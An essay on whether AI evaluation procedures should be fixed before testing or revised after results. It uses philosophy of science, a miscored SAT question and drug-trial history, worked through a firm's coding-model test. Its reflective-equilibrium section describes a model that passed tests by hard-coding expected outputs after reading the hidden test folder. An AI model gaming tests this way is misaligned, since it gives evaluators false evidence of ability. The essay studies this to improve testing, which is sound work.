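# Whether evaluation procedures can be fixed in advance or must be revised by their results

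## What an evaluation procedure is, and what fixing it in advance would mean

Companies, government institutes and independent testers test artificial intelligence systems to find out what the systems can do, and use the results to decide whether to release a system, restrict it or add safeguards. An evaluation procedure consists of the property being tested, the tasks, the conditions under which the system attempts them, the rule for scoring its answers, and the decision that follows from the score. Philosophers have long asked of scientific method what designers of these procedures must also ask, which is whether they can settle the procedure before seeing any results, on grounds that no result could overturn, or must let the results change it. Allowing a company to rewrite a test after a bad score lets it turn a fail into a pass, but forbidding this could leave the company acting on a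 score it knows to be wrong.

The field has no settled vocabulary for evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws together recommendations from earlier papers, found that people use the word "evaluation" for anything from a narrow measurement of performance to an assessment of systemic risk. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The nearest official term to "evaluation procedure" is "evaluation protocol", which appears in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. A protocol covers the choice of test items, the format of the prompts, the way testers query the model and the scoring of its outputs.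 An evaluation procedure also includes the purpose of the test and what happens because of the result.

### The parts of a procedure

Suppose a firm has trained a model to write software and wants to know whether the model is good enough to sell. The firm writes 100 programming tasks. Each comes with hidden tests, which are small programs that run the model's code and check what it produces. The model gets one attempt at each task and earns a point if its code passes all the hidden tests. The firm will release the model if it scores 80 or more. The firm writes all of this down in March and runs the evaluation in April, and the model scores 78.

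The construct is the property that the firm wants to measure, here coding ability, as distinct from the score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that testers can't measure such an ability directly, as they could a person's height, so they have to infer it from performance on something else. They often have little evidence to support that inference. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for language models. It found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property. If "coding ability" includes repairing other people's code or asking a customer what a vague request means, the firm's 100 short, self-contained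 tasks may miss much of it.

The tasks are a sample from a far larger set that the firm could have written. The harness is the software and settings through which the model attempts them. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) lists its parts: the standing instructions to the model, the tools it can call, how the output of those tools returns to it, and how the conversation is trimmed when it grows too long. The choice of harness can change a score considerably. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). That 9.5-point gap is much larger than the two points by which the firm's model fell short. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that the effects occur in particular pairings of model and harness, and that the same harness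 can raise one model's score and lower another's, so no single harness is best for every model.

The harness is either a nuisance or part of what the firm is testing, depending on the construct. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends running models in several harnesses if the question is about the model itself. If the question is about the product customers will use, which includes the harness, then variation between harnesses is part of what is being tested. The firm's phrase "coding ability" doesn't specify which question it meant, and the firm should have decided that in March.

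The scoring rule defines which outputs count as success and how to add them up. In the example, the rule is one attempt per task and one point per solved task. If the firm instead gave the model five attempts and counted a task as solved when any one of them worked, the score would reflect the model's best attempt at each task rather than what a customer can expect of it. The International Network's guide warns that such choices change what a test measures.

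The interpretation is the claim the firm bases on the score, for instance that a model with 80 points can handle its customers' routine programming jobs. Testing specialists use "validity" to mean the degree to which evidence supports such an interpretation and its use, so the same 100 tasks could be valid for one purpose and not for another. The threshold ties an action to the score, so the firm releases the model at 80 but not at 79. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered that interpretation of the results beforehand.

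### Fixed in time and independent in justification

People often confuse two senses in which the firm's procedure could be called fixed. The first is that the firm wrote the procedure down before it had the results. It did so in March, and a dated file would prove it. Preregistration, the practice of recording hypotheses, measures and analysis before seeing the data, fixes a procedure in this sense.

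The other question, about justification, is whether the correctness of the procedure depends on what it finds. For some procedures, such as a fair lottery, it does not. The winner is whoever holds the ticket that is drawn, so no particular winner could show that the organisers should have drawn in some other way. Methodological essentialism is the view that inquiry is somewhat like this, in that its proper inputs, methods or goals are settled before and independently of its findings. But a coding test, unlike a lottery, can get the result wrong, because how well the model can program does not depend on the test.

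Suppose an engineer then reads the 22 programs that failed and finds that four of them do exactly what the task descriptions asked. One description asked for a list of invoices in order of date, but the hidden test also required invoices with the same date to be in order of their number, which the description never mentioned. The other three programs failed for similar reasons. With sound hidden tests, the model would have scored 82 instead of 78. Nobody had changed the procedure since March, so it was fixed in time. But it was not independent in justification, because the firm relied on the hidden tests believing that they accept correct programs, and the April outputs show that they rejected four.

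Something very similar happened with the Scholastic Aptitude Test, the American college entrance exam, in May 1982. One question showed a small circle rolling around a larger one with three times its radius, and asked how many revolutions the small circle would make before returning to its starting point. The answer key, fixed in advance, listed three. The correct answer is four, because rolling around a circle instead of along a straight line adds a turn, but four was not among the options. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) reported that three high-school students had separately proved the answer was four. Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers later concluded in *Was There One Distractor Too Many?* (1983) that the question could also be considered ambiguous, because it did not specify the frame of reference.

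The answer key was already wrong when it was written, and anyone who worked the problem could have found the error before the exam. The students' discovery changed only what the examiners had reason to believe about the key. A defender of fixed methods can also point out that the rule of giving credit only for correct answers never changed. The example still shows that setting a procedure down in advance is no evidence that it is right.

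A rule can also be set late for reasons that don't depend on the results. Suppose the firm forgot to say in March how to score a program that never finishes running. In May, an engineer who has seen neither the scores nor the programs decides that any program still running after an hour has failed.

### Kinds of revision

Once the firm has repaired the four faulty tasks, it has to decide which results the repair applies to. A prospective revision applies only to later tests. If the revision is prospective, the firm publishes a second version of its test in May, the score of 78 stands, and the model must take the new version if the firm still wants to release it. Retroactive rescoring applies the change to existing results. If the firm rescores retroactively, it runs the repaired hidden tests on the April programs, gets a score of 82, and releases the model.

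The College Board, which sponsors the American exam, began recalculating the mathematics scores of 300,000 students and told 3,000 colleges, which had already received some of the old scores, to expect new ones. Officials said that most scores would stay the same and that some might move by up to 10 points on a scale of 200 to 800. The Board dropped the question instead of correcting the key because none of the options was right. If the firm did the same, its model would have 78 points out of 96, or 81.25%. That would meet a threshold of 80% but not one of 80 solved tasks, and the firm wrote only "80" in its document, without specifying which it meant.

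If an older model scored 79 on the same test last year, the firm has to rescore that model too, or the two scores will no longer be comparable. Partly for this reason, the International Network's guide recommends giving evaluations version numbers, so that anyone can trace a score to the version that produced it.

Evaluators can also revise a procedure during a study, before the final verdict, or between studies. The guide allows a fair amount of revision during a study. Evaluators may adjust prompts so that a model understands a task better, and may refine the marking criteria for open-ended answers after seeing early outputs. They should record each change and its effect, and make the changes using different items from those used for the reported score. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and keeping the other 20 to 30% unseen until the final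 run. This has a drawback for the firm, because with 75 of its tasks used for tuning, the release decision would rest on the remaining 25, each worth four percentage points.

Medicine has a more developed form of revision within a study. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on data from the trial itself. In a trial of the drug Eliprodil for severe head injury, the researchers were unsure how many patients they needed because they did not know what proportion of untreated patients would recover, or how fully. They planned in advance to look at the pooled outcomes partway through, without separating treated from untreated patients, and to enlarge the trial if necessary. The results led them to increase the number of patients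 from 400 to 450.

The same guidance separates changes by what prompts them. If a sponsor compares how the treated and untreated groups are doing and then makes an unplanned change, such as dropping a group of patients or switching the main outcome, it becomes hard to control the chance of approving a drug that does not work. The FDA strongly discourages sponsors from making such changes without first meeting with the agency. A change based only on information from outside the trial, such as a safety finding in another study, does not affect the validity of the statistical inference. But people who have seen both kinds of information can rarely prove which one prompted the change.

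The firm could easily be in that position. Suppose another laboratory reports in May that solutions to twelve of the 100 tasks have been on a public website for years, so a model could have memorised them. The report does not depend on the score of 78, but the firm knows the score when it decides whether the report is serious enough to act on, and it can work out how dropping the twelve tasks would affect its release.

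Testers also cannot count on their own results to reveal every fault. Wainer (1981), in *Pyramid Power*, examined a mathematics question with a wrong answer key on the preliminary version of the American college exam. He found that even a detailed statistical analysis of the responses of almost 830,000 students would have given no clue to the mistake.

### Two simple answers

One simple rule is to fix the whole evaluation procedure before seeing any results. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), a machine-learning preprint, follows a strict version of this rule. Before taking a measurement, its authors file their thresholds, test sets, statistics and even the wording of their possible conclusions, together with a digital fingerprint of the file. Once they have seen data, they never lower a threshold or choose a new statistic. All three tests in their first stage failed, and each failure determined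 the design of the next stage, but they apply such lessons only to measurements they have not yet made.

The difficulty with this answer is that a fixed procedure may be wrong. The firm would have to withhold its model for scoring 78, even though it knew that four programs marked as failures were correct. Repairing the test for next year's model would not change this year's decision. If the hidden tests instead let bad programs through, the firm would have to release a model that it knew had reached 80 only because of the faulty tests.

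The other simple answer is to let results change any part of the procedure, so that testers fix any test that turns out to be faulty. But people can bend a revisable procedure towards the verdict they want, even if they are honest. The engineer read the 22 failures because the score of 78 was disappointing, but nobody read the 78 successes. If three of those passed only because their hidden tests were too lax, the fully corrected score is 79 and the firm should not release. The firm would then have made the wrong decision because it checked only the failures, even though each of the four repairs was justified.

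With deliberate effort, people can go much further. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, gave language models two tasks where they knew there was no effect to find. In one, the models had to identify which scientific peer reviews were written by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before such tools were publicly available, so the true share was presumably zero. By varying the instructions, output format and settings, the researchers got some models to report a share above 3%, their threshold for a false finding. Seven of their configurations produced a false effect on one model, but only one of the seven did so on the next eligible model released. A reader who reran one of the other six on the original model might well get the same false result and take it for a successful replication.

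## Methodological essentialism, and whether some rules of testing must never change

A defender of fixed procedures can admit that the firm's hidden tests were faulty and still insist that the standard for judging repairs must stay the same. The firm may repair its tasks or change its harness, but if it could also change that standard whenever it liked, it could justify any repair. Philosophers of science had much the same argument about scientific method in the 1980s.

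Methodological essentialism combines three claims about what we can settle in advance of an inquiry. Essentialism about inputs holds that we can settle what counts as evidence. The firm might decide, for instance, that only the result of running a program counts, so that no customer's complaint could ever bear on whether the model can code. Essentialism about methods holds that we can settle how to get from evidence to a conclusion, such as by giving every model one attempt at each task. Essentialism about goals holds that we can settle what the inquiry is for, such as predicting how well a model will do customers' routine programming jobs.

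A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. The firm could commit permanently to predicting how well models do customers' jobs, and still change its tasks and scoring every year as it learned which predicted best. It could also keep the same 100 tasks and scoring forever, but use the scores first to decide on releases and later to look for models that could write malicious software.

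In this section, "methodological essentialism" concerns how the firm may go about discovering anything. The philosopher Karl Popper used the phrase for a different view, that science should seek the essences of things. Someone who holds that view would want the firm to discover what coding ability really is.

The philosopher Kenneth Walden rejects all three claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites him for the idea that reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust general rules and judgements about cases to each other, is a negative method, the one left once we accept that nobody can set the criteria for success before fully considering the subject. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) cites him for the related claim that nobody can work out a priori, meaning without investigation, which particular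 things justify a belief, or exactly what part perception plays. Beisbart and Brun compare this to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A reliabilist doesn't have to list the reliable processes, because finding them takes research. Similarly, the firm can know that it wants tasks that predict customers' results without yet knowing which tasks those are. Beisbart and Brun leave open whether the goals of an inquiry can also be revised, so even people who reject fixed inputs may hesitate to reject fixed goals.

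In his doctoral dissertation, *One and the Same Reason*, Walden (2011) argued that reason's power to question our attitudes must have no fixed limit. If we could check our attitudes only against a closed set of other attitudes, once everything in the set agreed, we could no longer ask whether the whole set was mistaken. His subject was reason in general, but the firm would be in a similar position if it could check its hidden tests only against the document it wrote in March. The faulty invoice test was part of that document and so agreed with it perfectly.

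Someone who rejects essentialism can still think that some rules are better than others and that the rules don't all change at once. Sankey (1996) reports in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism* that the philosopher Larry Laudan claimed only that scientists had abandoned or significantly altered some rather central principles of method, and that he saw no grounds for holding any particular rule immune from revision. A rule can have so much evidence behind it that nobody has a reason to doubt it today. The anti-essentialist denies only that anyone could have known the rule was right regardless of what inquiry found.

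### Rules of method as claims about what works

Laudan called his position normative naturalism. It is naturalist because it treats questions about method as questions about the world, to be answered with evidence, and normative because the answers bear on what scientists ought to do. Laudan analyzed a rule of method as an abbreviated claim about means and ends. Popper, for example, told scientists to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, which are assumptions added to a theory only to rescue it from an awkward result. Laudan rewrote this rule as a conditional: if you want to develop very risky theories, you ought to avoid ad hoc hypotheses.

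The main argument against essentialism about methods builds on this analysis:

1. A rule for testing recommends a means to an end, and it is a good rule only if the means does lead to the end.
2. Whether it does is a fact about the world, which could have been otherwise.
3. People learn such facts by inquiry, and may turn out to have been wrong about them.
4. So the findings of inquiry can show that a rule for testing is a bad one.

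The firm gives its model one attempt at each task. In Laudan's form, its rule is that if you want to know how often the model will solve a customer's problem, you ought to give it one attempt. This assumes that customers ask once and use what they get. Suppose the firm then finds from its records that most customers run the model five times and keep the first program that works. One attempt now underestimates what those customers get from the model. This gives the firm a reason to change its scoring rule that doesn't depend on what its model scored in April.

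An essentialist can reply that not every rule depends on facts of this kind. Sankey points out that Popper's rule is an awkward example for Laudan, because it may be true by definition that patching a theory makes it less risky, in which case the connection needs no evidence. Laudan accepted that such conceptual points matter to method alongside evidence. Testing has rules like this too. If the firm reports the percentage of tasks its model solved, it has to divide by the number of tasks it counted, and no discovery about models or customers could change that. The argument therefore applies only to rules that take some fact for granted, though these include almost everything the firm wrote down in March.

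A rule can also be replaced without any finding against it. To recommend a method is to claim that it is the best available way to reach the goal, so Laudan requires evidence that it beats the alternatives. If somebody invented a test that predicted customers' results better than the firm's 100 tasks did, the firm would have a reason to switch even though its own test worked as well as before.

*Laudan, Intuition and Normative Naturalism* (Sankey, 2020) describes an earlier way in which Laudan tried to evaluate methods. In 1977 he proposed to judge a theory of scientific rationality by whether it agreed with the intuitions of scientifically educated people about certain episodes in the history of science. By 1986 he had given this up. If people adopt a theory of method only because it agrees with their intuitions, they can't use it to criticise those intuitions. People's intuitions also differ,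 and rival theories might fit all the same episodes. He decided to judge a rule instead by whether scientists who followed it achieved what it was supposed to achieve.

The firm could make the mistake that Laudan later saw in his own earlier approach. If it trusts its test because the test ranks five well-known models in the order its engineers expected, it has no basis for using the test to show that the engineers' ranking was wrong. Records of how the five models performed for customers would be better evidence, because they could show that both the engineers' ranking and the test's were wrong.

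### How aims, methods and facts correct one another

In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan set out a wider model of how science changes, to explain why scientists so often agree and why they sometimes don't. Philosophers who thought that shared rules determined which theory to choose could explain the agreement, but had little to say about the disputes. Those who rejected the idea of a fixed method could account for disputes but had trouble explaining why scientists agree so often.

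Laudan blamed an assumption that he thought both camps shared, that justification runs only from aims to methods to facts. On this view, scientists settle disagreements about facts by appealing to shared methods, and disagreements about methods by appealing to shared aims. If they disagree about aims, they have nothing further to appeal to. In Laudan's alternative, which he called the reticulated (net-like) model, justification runs in every direction. Aims still help to justify methods, but facts can show that a method fails to achieve its aim, and knowledge of the world and of the available methods can show that an aim cannot be achieved. Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, explains that scientists keep one or two of the three (aims, methods and facts) fixed for the time being while they challenge another. For example, the firm kept its aim and its records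 of what customers do when it reconsidered the number of attempts.

Laudan criticised aims mainly by showing that nobody could achieve them. He held that it makes no sense to keep pursuing a goal one believes to be unachievable in principle. Suppose the firm had set out to establish that its model would never write a faulty program. Running the model on 100 tasks could not establish that, however carefully the firm chose them, so the firm should aim instead to estimate how often the model fails.

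The philosopher Harvey Siegel objected that evidence can show that an aim is unachievable, but not that we ought to give up unachievable aims. The rule that we ought to give them up therefore seems to stand outside the process of correction. Freedman answers that we can discover the rule by studying how scientists behave, just as we discover other facts. But she recognises that if the rule's authority comes from scientific practice, it could change along with that practice, so Laudan can't declare it permanent. She concludes that anyone who draws the standards of science from its practice must accept a kind of relativism, in which those standards depend on context. Even so, she thinks we can still criticise scientists as irrational.

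### How discoveries changed the testing of drugs

Drug testing is a concrete example of methods changing in response to facts. *The Laws of Scientific Change*, a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, illustrates this with a thought experiment about a series of sleeping pills. The pills are fictional and the sequence is tidier than real history, but the chapter bases it on how researchers came to test medicines.

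Researchers first give a pill to people with insomnia and ask whether they sleep better. Many do, so the researchers accept that the pill works. Some years later they realise that other things could have caused the improvement, such as changes in the patients' diet, exercise or stress. They therefore test the next pill in a controlled trial, dividing the patients into two groups and giving the pill to only one. If diet and stress affect both groups alike, a much greater improvement in the treated group is probably due to the pill.

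Researchers then discover the placebo effect, in which patients improve because they believe they are receiving a treatment. Only one group in the controlled trial had this belief, so the comparison was unfair. For the third pill, the researchers run a blind trial, in which the untreated group gets sugar pills that patients can't tell apart from the real ones. Finally, researchers find that the people handing out the pills can unintentionally reveal which ones are real, and that picking up on these cues makes patients improve. They then use a double-blind trial, in which neither the patients nor the people handing out the pills know which ones are real.

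None of these discoveries was about whether a particular sleeping pill works. A company hoping its pill would pass and a rival hoping it would fail had the same evidence for the placebo effect and the same reason to add sugar pills to the trial. The firm's engineer was in a worse position because he looked for faulty tests only after the model had fallen two points short.

Each discovery also cast doubt on verdicts researchers had already reached. The patients who took the first pill may have slept better because the weather improved. The researchers had no untreated group to compare them with, so rescoring can't settle this and they would have to hold a new trial. The firm, by contrast, could run repaired hidden tests on the programs its model wrote in April.

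The chapter draws a general principle from such cases, the law of method employment. Under this law, a scientific community comes to use a method only when the method follows logically from theories the community accepts and other methods it already uses. In the case of the blind trial, researchers already required a trial to separate a drug's effects from all other effects. Once they accepted the theory that believing in a treatment can make patients better, it followed that a trial must separate the drug's effects from those of belief. It doesn't strictly follow that researchers must use sugar pills, since another design might also work. The law therefore explains the new requirement more fully than it explains the use of sugar pills to meet it.

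The law describes how communities change their methods, but it doesn't guarantee that the new methods are better. A community that accepted a false theory could deduce a bad method from it. If the firm misread its records and concluded that customers run the model five times, it would change its scoring rule for the worse and still conform to the law. Laudan also asks for evidence that the new method achieves its aim more reliably than the old one. eCampusOntario acknowledges that the wider community of historians and philosophers of science hasn't accepted the theory the law belongs to. More of them doubt than believe that there can be a general theory of scientific change.

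The chapter infers from the law, and from the fact that our theories about the world may be wrong, that any method which assumes at least one such theory could in principle change. This is the numbered argument above, with the explicit limit that it doesn't cover methods that assume no facts. But methods can assume more than they appear to. One very general method is to accept a hypothesis when its predictions come true, even if it concerns things that nobody can observe directly, such as elementary particles. According to the chapter, scientists tolerate such hypotheses only because they believe there is more to the world than they can see. Someone who believed that only observable things exist would have no reason to do the same.

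### Worrall's case for fixed principles

The philosopher John Worrall reviewed Laudan's book in 1988 and argued that it led to relativism. Someone who says that double-blind trials are an improvement on simple ones must be judging them by some standard. If every standard can change, then hers is just the current one, and the improvement is real only, as Worrall put it, "relative to the standards that we happen to accept now". Someone with older standards might judge the same change to be a step backwards, and nothing would make her right and him wrong. Worrall concluded that science needs an unchanging core of principles for evaluating theories. He did not think those principles could come from the aims of science, because he considered discussion of aims unsuited to settling disputes about method.

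This worry also applies to a firm that revises its tests. Suppose the firm replaces its hidden tests and, at the same time, its criteria for judging them. When it announces that the new version of its benchmark is better, it may be reporting only that it now prefers the new version.

Worrall's side can also argue from the drug trials. We can describe all four designs as applications of a single rule, which is to exclude other explanations before concluding that a drug works. On this reading, researchers never changed their method. They learned that stress, belief and unintended cues can all make patients sleep better, and they applied the old rule to each new explanation. The law of method employment also seems to depend on such a rule, because the placebo effect gives researchers no reason to use sugar pills unless they already want to separate a drug's effects from everything else.

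Laudan held that the rules for appraising theories changed when physicists stopped thinking of light as particles and came to think of it as a wave. This revolution was one of his main examples, but Abímbólá (2006), in *A critique of Methodological Naturalism*, argues that it doesn't support the claim that there have been radical changes of method.

The constant-rule reading of the drug trials seems correct but limited. The researchers who ran the first simple trial would presumably have agreed that they should rule out other explanations, but said they knew of none worth worrying about. It's also hard to imagine a discovery that would overturn the rule, because showing that a drug works means showing that the drug, and not something else, produced the improvement. The argument against fixed methods doesn't apply to this rule because the rule assumes no facts about patients, pills or doctors.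 But for the same reason, nobody could have designed a double-blind trial from the rule alone. They also had to know that patients' beliefs about their treatment can affect how they respond, and that doctors can reveal which treatment they are giving.

### Laudan's reply and the regress of justifications

Laudan replied in 1989 that Worrall had misunderstood the relativist, whose objection is that nobody can justify a standard without assuming the very thing in dispute, not that standards change. The objection applies equally to a standard that has never changed. If scientists had always reasoned in the same way, a relativist could still ask what made that way better than any other. Similarly, fifty years of use would not have made the wrong answer key on the American college entrance exam any more accurate. Laudan compared Worrall's answer to a bumper sticker proclaiming that "scientists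 always do it the same way".

Laudan thinks we need evidence that some methods work better than others, and Sankey argues that such evidence also answers Worrall's worry about progress. Suppose researchers test a sugar pill in both a simple trial and a blind trial. In the simple trial, many patients report sleeping better, so the pill passes. In the blind trial, both groups receive sugar and do about equally well, so it fails. The researchers who relied on simple trials wanted to know which drugs work, and their method approved one that doesn't. This gives them a reason to switch to blind trials that doesn't depend on already preferring them.

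But it depends on a shared aim. A doctor who only wants her patients to sleep better, whether because of a pill's chemistry or their belief in it, would not object to a test that passes a pill because of the placebo effect. Laudan would say that aims are open to rational criticism too, but his main criticism of an aim is that nobody can achieve it, and hers can be achieved. The sugar pill experiment can't show that she should care about something else.

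Worrall replied to Laudan that relativism is inevitable if it is a demand for justification. The evidence from the sugar pill supports blind trials only if the researchers are justified in accepting it. They might support it with further evidence, but someone could question that too. The series of justifications must either continue forever, go round in a circle, or stop at something that has no justification. Worrall thought the honest course was to stop. When a sceptic presses hard enough, he wrote, one can only "dig in one's heels" and assert certain basic principles of rationality without further argument.

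Laudan had already suggested a stopping place in 1987, a principle for choosing between rival methods that he labelled R1. If one kind of action has consistently promoted a goal in the past and a rival kind has failed to, we should assume the first is more likely to promote that goal in future. Under R1, for example, we should prefer blind trials to simple ones if blind trials have regularly caught useless drugs that simple trials let through.

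He gave two reasons for accepting R1. Philosophers of science with otherwise very different theories of method could arguably all agree to it, and it appears to be a sound rule for learning from experience. If R1 isn't sound, he added, no general rule is. Sankey points out that agreement alone can't show R1 to be true, because everyone might be mistaken. Sankey thinks the agreement instead gives people who disagree about a method some common ground for settling the dispute. The case for R1's truth therefore depends on the claim about learning from experience. Sankey reads this claim as the minimal point that we can't make sense of learning from experience unless we treat the past as some guide to the future.

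A sceptic can still ask what justifies R1, and Sankey accepts that the regress could start again there, but he denies that this matters very much. The sceptic wants an ultimate justification, which scientists neither have nor look for, and Laudan can reasonably refuse to supply one. This seems right, because even if no rule has an ultimate justification, it follows that all rules are equally good only if no other kind of justification counts. The experiment with the sugar pill is a reason to prefer blind trials even if nobody can defend it against every possible doubt.

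Sankey concludes that Laudan's position can withstand the threat of relativism, but by then the two sides are closer than they were at the start. Worrall wanted principles that never change, and Laudan ends up relying on a principle that he expects almost everyone to share. Sankey says that R1 is itself open to revision, because it depends on the past being a reliable guide, which might not always be so. In practice, though, R1 may be permanent, because it's hard to see how anyone could revise it on the evidence. The evidence would have to be a long record of methods that worked well and then stopped working, and anyone who inferred from it that good records will be a poor guide in future would be relying on a past record.

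### What an unchanging rule would settle for someone designing a test

The firm could adopt two rules in March that it would probably never need to revise. One is to rule out other explanations before concluding that a high score shows coding ability, and the other is to prefer methods with a better record. Even with both rules, the firm would still have to design almost all of its test.

The firm would first have to decide which explanations are rivals, and this depends on its goal. Suppose the model scores well because the harness automatically corrects the model's mistakes. That is a rival explanation only if the firm wants to know about the model itself, not the whole product that customers will buy.

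An evaluator would also have to know which rival explanations are serious, and only research can establish that. Researchers have measured large differences between harnesses, which is a good reason to control for the harness. Before anyone had measured them, a firm could have run each model in whichever harness was convenient and honestly believed it had ruled out the important alternatives. The first researchers to test sleeping pills were in the same position with the placebo effect.

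The designs that satisfy the rule in medicine don't transfer automatically either, because whether to conceal which model wrote a program depends on who or what is marking it. A hidden test is a small program that marks the same code the same way whichever model wrote it, so the firm gains nothing by removing the models' names. But if the firm also asks engineers to mark the programs for readability, they might be more generous to programs that they know their own company's model wrote, and the firm should then remove the names.

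A sugar pill also has no obvious counterpart in a coding test. The firm could submit an empty program for every task, which would expose any hidden test lax enough to accept it, but not a test that accepts a program with a subtle error. To design a better check, the firm would first need to know what kinds of error its model tends to make.

The constant rule does settle one of the firm's disputes, over whether it was enough for the engineer to check only the failures. If the firm must rule out other explanations for a failure, it must do the same for a success, because a lax test can explain a pass just as a faulty one can explain a fail. Under the rule, the firm therefore cannot claim 82 points based on the engineer's repairs alone. This is useful because a firm that wanted to release its model would be tempted to do so.

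If a full check of passes and failures brings the score to 79, the rule about rival explanations can't determine whether the firm should act on that figure or on the 78 it recorded in April. The firm would withhold the model either way, but with one fewer lax test the corrected score would have been 80. The rule also doesn't determine how high the threshold should be. That depends on how much harm releasing a bad model would do, compared with what the firm and its customers would lose if it withheld a good one.

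R1 is of limited help because many tests of AI systems have no long record. Even where a record exists, someone has to decide whether the next case is of the same kind. A set of tasks may have predicted customers' results accurately for the last three models. If the next model is the first to be trained on those tasks, that record may be worthless. To know this, the firm has to understand why the tasks predicted well, but R1 compares only how often methods have succeeded.

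The rule about rival explanations also has no stopping point. There is always another possible reason why a program passed or failed, and an engineer who wants the model to reach 80 could keep finding genuine ones until it does. To prevent this, the firm needs a more specific rule. It might require someone who hasn't seen the scores to check a random sample of 20 programs and then stop. That would constrain the engineer, but it works only if 20 programs are enough to reveal the common faults and the checker can't guess which result the firm wants, and the firm could be wrong about both.

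## Reflective equilibrium in the design of a test

Suppose the firm does ask a colleague who hasn't seen the scores to check 20 programs at random. One task was to write a program that calculates the cost of posting a parcel from its weight and destination. The hidden tests cover five parcels, and the model's program gets all five right. The colleague opens it and finds only a list of those five parcels and their correct charges. For any other parcel, the program returns zero. Programmers call this hard-coding the expected outputs. The model could do it because the harness had let it read the folder where the firm kept the hidden tests.

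Under the rule the firm wrote in March, a program is correct if it passes the hidden tests, so this one is correct. The colleague is sure it isn't. Reflective equilibrium describes how to resolve such conflicts without treating either the rule or the judgement about the case as final, so it appeals to people who, like Walden, doubt that anyone can set the criteria in advance.

### From rules of inference to theories of justice

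The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed the method in the 1950s to explain what justifies rules of logic. We can justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, but then we need to know what makes the rule valid. Goodman answered that we use rules and inferences to correct each other. In the passage that Beisbart and Brun quote, he wrote that we amend a rule if it yields an inference we won't accept, and reject an inference if it violates a rule we won't amend.

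Suppose someone accepts the rule that if most members of a group can do something, any given member probably can. Since most Swedes can swim, the rule implies that Astrid, a three-week-old Swede, probably can too. Nobody will accept that conclusion, so the rule has to change, perhaps by requiring people to use everything they know about Astrid. In the gambler's fallacy, by contrast, someone sees a fair coin land heads five times and infers that tails is now more likely. The inference feels natural to him, but it violates the rule that one toss of a fair coin doesn't affect the next. If he understands that rule, he will keep it and give up the inference.

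John Rawls named the method and brought it into moral and political philosophy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted people to start from "considered judgements", which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose from the answer. The engineer who read the 22 failures in the hope of finding two more points did not meet the last condition. The colleague who hadn't seen the scores comes closer. Rawls treated even considered judgements as provisional, and a person may end up abandoning them.

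In a narrow reflective equilibrium, people find principles that match their initial judgements and change those judgements only slightly. Rawls described this version but did not endorse it, because it mostly organizes opinions people already hold. In a wide reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed in 1979, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about how the world works.

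In their introduction to a collection of papers on the method, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) summarise the philosopher Manuel Cordes's example of background knowledge changing a principle. British law had a principle against re-examining cases that the courts had already decided. After DNA testing arrived, the principle conflicted with people's convictions about particular cases and was abandoned. A change in belief about what evidence could show led to a change in a moral principle.

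### Three ways to deal with the parcel program

The firm can restore agreement by changing its rule, its verdict on the program, or the construct the test is supposed to measure. What it knows about programs and customers is relevant to each choice.

The easiest change to the rule is to add "except for the parcel program". That removes the conflict, but the next hard-coded program would still pass. A more general amendment would fail any program that contains a list of answers. This is justified because a list of five answers can satisfy any five tests, whatever the task. If the model has seen the tests, passing them is therefore very weak evidence that its program would handle a sixth parcel correctly.

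But suppose the colleague then opens a program that turns the number of a month into its name. It consists of a list of twelve names, which is fine because there are only twelve months. The amended rule would fail this program, so the firm has to amend the rule again. The parcel program is faulty because it gives wrong charges, not because it contains a list. The firm should therefore call a program correct if it gives the right output for every input the task allows. It can test for this with inputs the model could not have seen, such as parcels chosen at random after the model has finished. Passing the hidden tests, which the March rule treated as the definition of correctness, is now only evidence of it.

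The firm could instead change the verdict. Suppose the task description had said that the customer only ever sends five standard parcels, and the hidden tests cover all five. Then the colleague should withdraw her objection, because a list of five charges does everything the customer needs and a sensible programmer might well have written it.

Finally, the firm could change the construct by announcing that its test measures the ability to make a given set of tests pass. The parcel program then counts as a genuine success and the score of 78 stands, but the firm can no longer cite that score as evidence that the model can do customers' programming jobs. Beisbart and Brun require that revisions not change the subject. In their example, a position that denies that promises have any normative force could hardly count as a theory of promises. Likewise, a test that gives full credit for copying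 the answers is hardly a test of coding ability.

A different construct might still be worth testing. If the firm wants to know whether its model exploits access to hidden tests, the parcel program is a very informative result, and the firm should write more tasks that leave those tests accessible. But that would be a second evaluation, and it wouldn't fix the first.

The firm should change the rule unless the customer has only five parcels. Anyone who doubts the colleague's verdict can give the program a sixth parcel and see that it charges nothing. Nobody has comparable evidence that passing five known tests makes a program correct.

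### A formal model of the trade-offs

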